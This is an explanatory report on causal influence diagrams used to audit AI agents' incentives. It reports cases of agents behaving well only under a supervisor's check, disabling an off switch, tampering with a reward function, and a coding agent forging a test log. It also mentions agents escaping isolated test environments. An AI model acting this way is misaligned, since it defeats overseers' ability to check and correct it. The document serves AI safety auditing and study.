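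Causal influence diagrams cannot represent some facts about how utility depends on its inputs. Suppose a shop's profit is the number of customers $X$ times the margin per customer, which depends only on the decision $D$. As long as there is at least one customer, the decision with the highest margin is best for every $X$, so observing $X$ has no value. But utility nodes can only be added together, so profit must be a single utility node that depends on both $X$ and $D$, and the test returns "possible" for $X$.

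### Computing the incentive in a filled-in model

An auditor who knows the reward function can avoid these limits by filling in the model and calculating the incentive directly. The PyCID library does part of this work. According to Fox and colleagues, it applies the four graphical tests to a diagram, and once the user has specified the probabilities and utilities, it can also find the optimal policy, calculate expected utility under an intervention and compute the value of information as a number. *Recent Releases of pycid*, a page on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, also lists a function for the numerical value of control. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed that the library's code had last changed in September 2023.

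The introductory example on the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page has the same three arrows as the coin game. A variable $S$ is $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, the agent sees it and chooses $D$ from the same two values, and the utility is $S \cdot D$. The agent earns 1 by copying $S$ but averages 0 if it cannot see $S$, so the value of information is 1. If we change the utility to $S + D$, the agent should always choose 1, and it averages 1 whether or not it sees $S$. The value of information is now 0, but the graphical test still returns "possible".

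In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed numerical tests for response incentives and instrumental control incentives as future work, to be added once the PyCID library supported structural causal models. PyCID describes each variable by a probability table, and as the sprinkler example showed, a table does not determine every counterfactual. Suppose the agent has to match an observation $W$, and $E$ is a fair coin toss. If $W = X \oplus E$, changing $X$ while $E$ stays fixed changes $W$ and therefore the decision, but if $W = E$, it changes neither. Both functions produce the same probability table for $W$ given $X$, but only the first model has a response incentive on $X$.

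For instrumental control, tables are sometimes enough. In the recommender example, an analyst can calculate the probability of each opinion after the neutral post, and the click rate of the polarising post for each opinion. The average of these click rates, weighted by the probabilities, is the nested counterfactual.

Even an auditor who knows the reward function may not know the probabilities. It may then be possible to bound the incentive over all plausible values. In the three-node diagram with an observation, let $p$ be the chance that $X=1$. If the advantages have opposite signs, the value of information is

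$$\min\bigl(p\,|\Delta_1|,\ (1-p)\,|\Delta_0|\bigr),$$

and if they have the same sign it is zero for every $p$. Consider again the gamble that pays 6 if $X=0$ and 10 if $X=1$. If the safe option pays 4, the gamble is always better, and the auditor can rule out any value of information without knowing $p$. If the safe option pays 8, the advantages are $-2$ and 2, and observing $X$ is worth at most 1. If the auditor also knows that $p$ is at least 0.9, the bound falls to 0.2.

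An auditor can bound the effect through a variable in the same way. Suppose the choice of post changes the chance that a user becomes polarised by at most 0.1, and for any given post the click rates of polarised and moderate users differ by at most 0.05. The effect through the user's opinion is then at most $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ clicks. An instrumental control incentive may still be present, but the auditor knows that the system could gain no more than this from it.

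For larger diagrams such formulas become unwieldy, and one can sample parameters instead. PyCID can generate random diagrams with random probability tables, and Fox and colleagues suggest using the library to see how quantities vary over the parameter space. The resulting shares depend on the sampling distribution, as they do in the small cases. The largest incentive in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest possible one, since the sample may miss the parameters that produce it. The tables can also become too large to fill in. For example, a utility with 20 binary parents needs more than a million entries.

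## 2019–2026: what an auditor may conclude from the tests

An auditor may have to judge an AI system before anyone knows its rewards and probabilities well enough to calculate an incentive. The auditor then works from a diagram and the results of the four tests. The table gives the strongest claim each result supports about a variable $X$ in a diagram with one decision.

| Test | After "impossible" | After "possible" |
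|---|---|---|
| Value of information | "In every compatible model, observing $X$ before deciding adds nothing to the agent's best attainable expected utility." | "In at least one compatible model, observing $X$ before deciding raises the agent's best attainable expected utility." |
| Value of control | "In every compatible model, choosing how $X$ is determined adds nothing to the agent's best attainable expected utility." | "In at least one compatible model, choosing how $X$ is determined raises the agent's best attainable expected utility." |
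| Response incentive | "In every compatible model, at least one optimal policy makes the same decision under every intervention on $X$." | "In at least one compatible model, every optimal policy would change its decision under some intervention on $X$." |
| Instrumental control incentive | "In every compatible model and under every policy, the decision has no effect on utility through $X$." | "In at least one compatible model, there is a context in which the decision affects expected utility through $X$ under every optimal policy." |

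The negative results differ in which policies they cover. A negative result for instrumental control covers every policy, so it applies to an agent at any stage of training. A negative result for a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores $X$, and the trained agent may follow a different optimal policy. To conclude that no policy can respond to $X$, the auditor must check that the full diagram contains no directed path from $X$ to the decision. The negative results for value of information and value of control show only that observing or controlling $X$ would not raise the best attainable expected utility. An agent that already sees $X$ may still use it, even if it could do equally well without it.

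An auditor who gets a positive result may conclude that the system could have the incentive, but not that it does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) follows this rule, claiming only that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. It also gives an exception, in which the reward function already assigns the maximum reward to every state, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

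All the sentences in the table depend on the diagram being right. For a negative result, this means that every real influence has an arrow, the arrows are causal, the utility is what training optimises, and the diagram has the right number of decisions. Some uses of a negative result also require a near-optimal agent.

### Missing and extra arrows

A compatible model can lack an influence that the diagram shows, but it cannot have one that the diagram omits. If the auditor leaves out a real influence, the real system is not among the compatible models, and a negative result need not apply to it. Drawing an influence that does not exist is usually less serious, since at worst the test calls an incentive possible when the correct diagram would have ruled it out. An auditor who is unsure about an arrow between two environment variables is therefore safer drawing it.

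This rule does not hold for information links, because the agent's observations belong to the conditioning set of the requisite-observation test. Suppose a diagram wrongly shows that Mr Jones can see the weather itself. A forecast that depends only on the weather then becomes nonrequisite, and the test rules out any value in observing it, although the real Mr Jones relies on it. A missing information link can also make the test give a wrong result. In the game where a player has to guess one of two bits, suppose the diagram omits the link showing that she sees whether they differ. The test then rules out any value in observing the other bit, although observing it is worth 1/2. An auditor who is unsure what an agent observes should test every plausible version of the diagram.

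Common causes are easy to miss too. A model's noise variables are independent, so if two variables share a cause outside the diagram, the auditor has to add a node for it.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests require knowing the causal relationships, but note that these often follow from the design of the agent and its objective. But software does not always behave as designed. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached real outside systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. A diagram of the intended design would have lacked an arrow to those systems. Arrows can also appear during training, for instance when someone installs a new tool. Everitt and colleagues list such changes among the things that are hard to express in causal diagrams.

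### Two diagrams for the same data

Even unlimited data on how an agent behaves may not show which arrows are real. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues give two pairs of diagrams to illustrate this, and Carey prints functions for them. In the first pair, the agent chooses $D$ from 0 and 1, and a variable $X$ copies the choice. The utility has one of two forms:

- $U = X + D$, so the diagram has the arrows $D \to X$, $D \to U$ and $X \to U$.
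- $U = 2D$, so the diagram has only $D \to X$ and $D \to U$.

Under every policy, $X$ equals $D$ and $U$ equals $2D$ in both environments, so the joint distributions are identical. The optimal decision is $D = 1$, which gives a utility of 2. If $X$ instead had the value it would take under $D = 0$, the utility would be $0 + 1 = 1$ in the first environment but still 2 in the second, so only the first has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

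Both texts also state that $X$ has positive value of control in the first environment. With the printed functions, this is true only if $X$ can take values above 1. If $X$ can only be 0 or 1, the agent's decision already sets it to its best value. The first diagram admits positive value of control, but the model with binary $X$ is not an example of it.

In the second pair, $X$ and $Y$ are fair bits that are always equal, and the agent observes $X$. In the first environment $Y$ causes $X$, and in the second $X$ causes $Y$. The utility is again $X + D$. An agent that could set $Y$ would raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 2 in the first environment but gain nothing in the second. Neither environment has a response incentive on $Y$, because $D = 1$ is always best, but the first would have one if the agent instead earned 1 for matching $X$.

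Under the weaker notions of causality in the older influence-diagram literature, both members of each pair are valid diagrams of the same situation. An auditor who takes over a diagram from a decision analyst must therefore recheck its arrows. The auditor can distinguish the members of a pair by intervening on the variable itself. In the first pair, setting $X$ to 0 while the agent chooses 1 gives a utility of 1 in one environment and 2 in the other.

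### The objective that training optimises

The utility node should represent what the learning algorithm optimises, which can differ from the reward in the environment. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested this with environments in which the executed action may not be the one the agent chose, for example because a supervisor overrides it. They compared four algorithms:

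- *Q-learning* estimates the future reward of each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow.
- *Virtual Sarsa* assumes instead that the next action will be the one its current policy chooses.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that was actually executed, after any override.
- An *evolution strategy* varies whole policies and favours those that earn more reward.

Langlois and Everitt drew a separate diagram for each objective. The evolution strategy optimises reward in the real environment, including overrides, so its diagram allows incentives to avoid overrides by moving to states with less oversight and by making the policy itself look acceptable. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, so their diagram rules out both incentives. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the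 current action, so its diagram allows only the incentive to move to states with less oversight.

In the main experiment, an agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode and the agent receives −3.

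Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm in 100 independent runs of 10 million steps each. For each algorithm, all runs led to the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | Action in the simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
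| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task in both places would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation, but did not hide what it would do there. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. All four results match the diagrams. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they let the supervisor see that the reward is flawed.

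Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds, with 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch late in training, which they attribute to unstable training. An algorithm that doesn't learn to avoid being overridden therefore also doesn't learn to avoid damage to its own ability to act.

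A diagram of the real environment would have given the answer "possible" for all four algorithms, which is correct but less informative than the answers from the diagrams of their objectives. It is more dangerous to use Q-learning's diagram for a system trained with an evolution strategy, because the negative results would then be false. These environments are small enough for an algorithm to store a separate value for each state-action pair, and the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the algorithm tries every pair infinitely often. These results provide much weaker evidence about large neural networks.

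Designers can also change the objective on purpose. The method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* works like hypothetical clicks, but applies to any delicate part of the environment rather than only to a user's opinions. An auditor should test the diagram of the new objective, which has no arrows into the delicate part from the agent's actions or the rest of the state.

According to Carey, the method reduced the rate at which a simulated content recommender changed users' preferences, "at least in a toy model". But designers have to estimate how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's influence. If their estimate depends on what the agent did, the missing arrows reappear in the diagram.

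Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a training method from 2025, trains each action only on an immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of where the action is likely to lead. This removes the arrows from later states into that action's reward, but the agent may still have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

Even if the diagram shows the right training objective, the trained agent may pursue something else once conditions change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In the paper's example, a system reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the measurements but not the sunshine, so they cannot reward it for correct answers about sunshine. An honest system and one that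 predicts which answers people would accept as true may then earn the same reward throughout training.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show how often training produces a dishonest agent, and it does not rule out methods that examine the inside of the system. An auditor therefore cannot extend a negative result about the training reward to other goals the agent may have acquired, which would need their own utility node.

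### Optimality and other decisions

Some predictions hold only if the agent is close to optimal. For example, an auditor may predict that an agent won't seek a piece of information because it has no value, but a badly trained agent may seek it anyway. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly in systems capable enough to act on them, so a possible incentive identified by a test may affect the behaviour of a more capable successor even if it has no visible effect today.

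If the agent makes several decisions, the auditor can treat all but one of them as ordinary variables. Negative results for response and instrumental control incentives then hold whatever rules the agent follows in its other decisions. But the auditor must be clear about what the remaining decision represents. Langlois and Everitt draw the policy as the decision and add an information link from the rule for overriding actions, to show that training can adapt the policy to this rule. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram because the link could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. In the new version, each decision observes only the state.

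Other agents cause a further problem because they may adapt to the hypothetical change that a definition describes. The argument that information never has negative value assumes that no other agent reacts. Everitt and colleagues point out in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that an adversary who knows an agent has more information may act more cautiously, so the extra information can lower the agent's expected utility.

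The post also describes a system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor maximises the score, which depends on the action but not on the state that follows. A diagram with the actor as the only agent therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on that state. But the critic learns to predict rewards that do depend on that state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control it. According to the post, the single-decision tests apply if no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention, but in this system the critic does adapt.

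### An audit of a grader that reads a log

Suppose developers train a coding agent that reads a task and submits one script, which the environment runs. The script is supposed to produce a program that solves the task. A test program then runs hidden tests on the result and writes the outcome to a log. A grader reads the log and gives a reward of 1 if the log shows that all tests passed, and 0 otherwise. The script has permission to write to the log.

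A first diagram might have a single node for the log, with arrows from the script and from the test results. In this diagram, an instrumental control incentive on the log is possible. If the developers revoke the permission, the direct arrow from the script disappears, but the incentive is still possible because the script also affects the log through the test results, which is how the agent is supposed to earn its reward. With only one node for the log, the graphical test cannot distinguish honest influence from forgery.

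We therefore add a node for edits, meaning any change to the log that does not come from the test program:

- task → script
- task → hidden tests → test results
- script → test results → log → reward
- script → edits → log

An instrumental control incentive on the edits is possible because they lie on a path from the script to the reward. The developers can break this path by revoking write access, which removes the arrow from the script to the edits. They can also let the script edit its own copy of the log while the grader reads a separate one, which removes the arrow from the edits to the log that determines the reward.

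| Variable and test | Script can edit the log | Write access revoked | Grader reads a separate log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, instrumental control incentive | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Edits, value of control | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Log that the grader reads, instrumental control incentive | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Test results, instrumental control incentive | Possible | Possible | Possible |

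An invented example shows why the value of control matters here. Suppose the agent can submit either an honest script that tries to solve the task and passes the tests 60% of the time, or a forging script that only writes "all tests passed" into the log. With write access, forging earns a reward of 1 and solving earns 0.6 on average. If the forging script ran but, like the honest script, made no edits, the log would report failed tests and the reward would be 0. The model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on edits.

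Once the developers revoke write access, forging earns nothing and the agent does best by solving the task. But the value of control on edits rises from 0 to 0.4, because edits would still be worth making and the agent can no longer make them. If it found another way to edit the log, it would use it. With a separate log, edits to the agent's copy are worthless even if it can make them.

Seeing the hidden tests in advance could have value of information in all three versions, so the developers should protect them. There can be no response incentive on the hidden tests, because no path leads from them to the script. If the tests leaked into the task description, the diagram would need an arrow from the tests to the description, which would make a response incentive possible.

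### Evidence that the arrow is gone

After the developers revoke write access, they might train the agent again and find no edits in any log. This does not show that the script can't edit the log, because the agent may not have found a way to do it yet.

The developers could also run many random scripts. If none of 1,000 changes the log, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of random scripts would. But training searches for scripts that earn more reward, so it may find a rare one that random sampling misses. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. Random play would be very unlikely to uncover it.

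Better evidence comes from the construction of the environment and from deliberate attempts to defeat it:

- *Permissions.* The log is on a machine that the script has no credentials for, and someone has checked the actual settings as well as the design document.
- *Attacks.* Skilled people, or AI systems with this as their explicit goal, have tried to change the log from inside a script and failed.
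- *Repeated tests.* After each episode, a separate machine runs the tests again on the submitted program. If it repeatedly gets results that differ from the log, something besides the tests is probably affecting the log.

In the design with a separate log, an auditor can check more directly by keeping the script fixed, editing the agent's copy by hand, and seeing whether the reward changes. This kind of intervention distinguishes the pairs of diagrams in the 2021 appendix. But edits to the separate log need their own node, and the developers still have to show that the script cannot make them.

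If the evidence for revoked access is good, the auditor may write: "Provided that the script cannot edit the log, the choice of script has no effect on the reward through log edits, under any policy." This conclusion does not rule out other ways of cheating, such as altering the test program so that every test passes. The diagram includes such changes in the arrow from the script to the test results, so the auditor would have to add a node for them to test for them separately.

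### A reward function that people can correct

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues carry out a similar analysis for agents whose reward function can change during operation. In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but by mistake the initial reward function rewards rocks. A visit to the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on certain tiles. They work out what an optimal agent would do under three objectives:

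- An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and expects its later actions to follow whatever function it has by then, avoids the user and the tiles and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and plans as if that function would also guide its later actions, neither avoids the user nor changes the function itself. It ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

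For the last of these agents, the diagram rules out an instrumental goal to influence the reward function, assuming that the reward function does not directly affect the environment and that the reward depends on the state of the environment, not on what the reward function has become. Each assumption corresponds to missing arrows. The first fails if, for example, other people or systems can read the agent's reward function, and the agent may then want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

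The analysis also depends on which part of the environment counts as the reward function. A description that lists only states, actions and rewards does not specify that the tiles are part of the reward function or that avoiding the user counts as tampering. An auditor has to supply these labels, as with the edits to the log.

### When the tests are worth using

Carey considers the tests best suited to cases where experts know which variables influence which, but not by how much. Experts who know less than this cannot draw the diagram, while those with plenty of experimental data may be able to directly calculate the property they care about. Some environments have no fixed graph, because what happens early on determines which variables can influence which later. Carey suggests developing tests for probability trees or game trees to cover these.

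In 2024 he found that only a handful of works had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. One of them, by Ward and colleagues, applied a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive to language models. He gives several reasons for the small number: path-specific objectives require knowledge of how users' preferences develop, data on this can be expensive, and a redesigned system may perform worse than the original.

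The agent itself is one possible source of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey replies that real systems are not that general, and that their knowledge is spread over many weights and hard to extract. Without further assumptions, that knowledge would also lack the counterfactuals needed to measure an incentive's strength.

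He thinks the tests' yes-or-no answers limit their relevance to safety. In his work on shutdown, the guarantee that an AI system benefits its overseer rests on three conditions. The system must shut down whenever the overseer asks. It must ensure that the overseer asks whenever continuing would be worse in expectation than shutting down. Shutting down must never do net harm in expectation. All three conditions depend on exactly how one variable responds to another, which no test on the graph can establish. He recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than start from the concepts and look for applications.

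Unlike a more detailed analysis, the tests require no access to the inside of a system, so developers can apply them before the system exists. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues proposed using them to identify which sources of information and means of influence need extra protection, and to compare learning algorithms, since different algorithms can lead to different diagrams. A negative result for instrumental control also holds however capable the agent becomes, as long as the diagram remains accurate, while an experiment shows only what the present agent does.

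Drawing the diagram can be useful even before anyone runs a test. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write that their assumptions about the reward function would have been easy to miss without careful causal modelling, and that these assumptions turned out to correspond to real ways a design can fail. They do not expect the assumptions to hold fully in every application, but designers who know them can judge how far they hold in each case and what follows if they don't.
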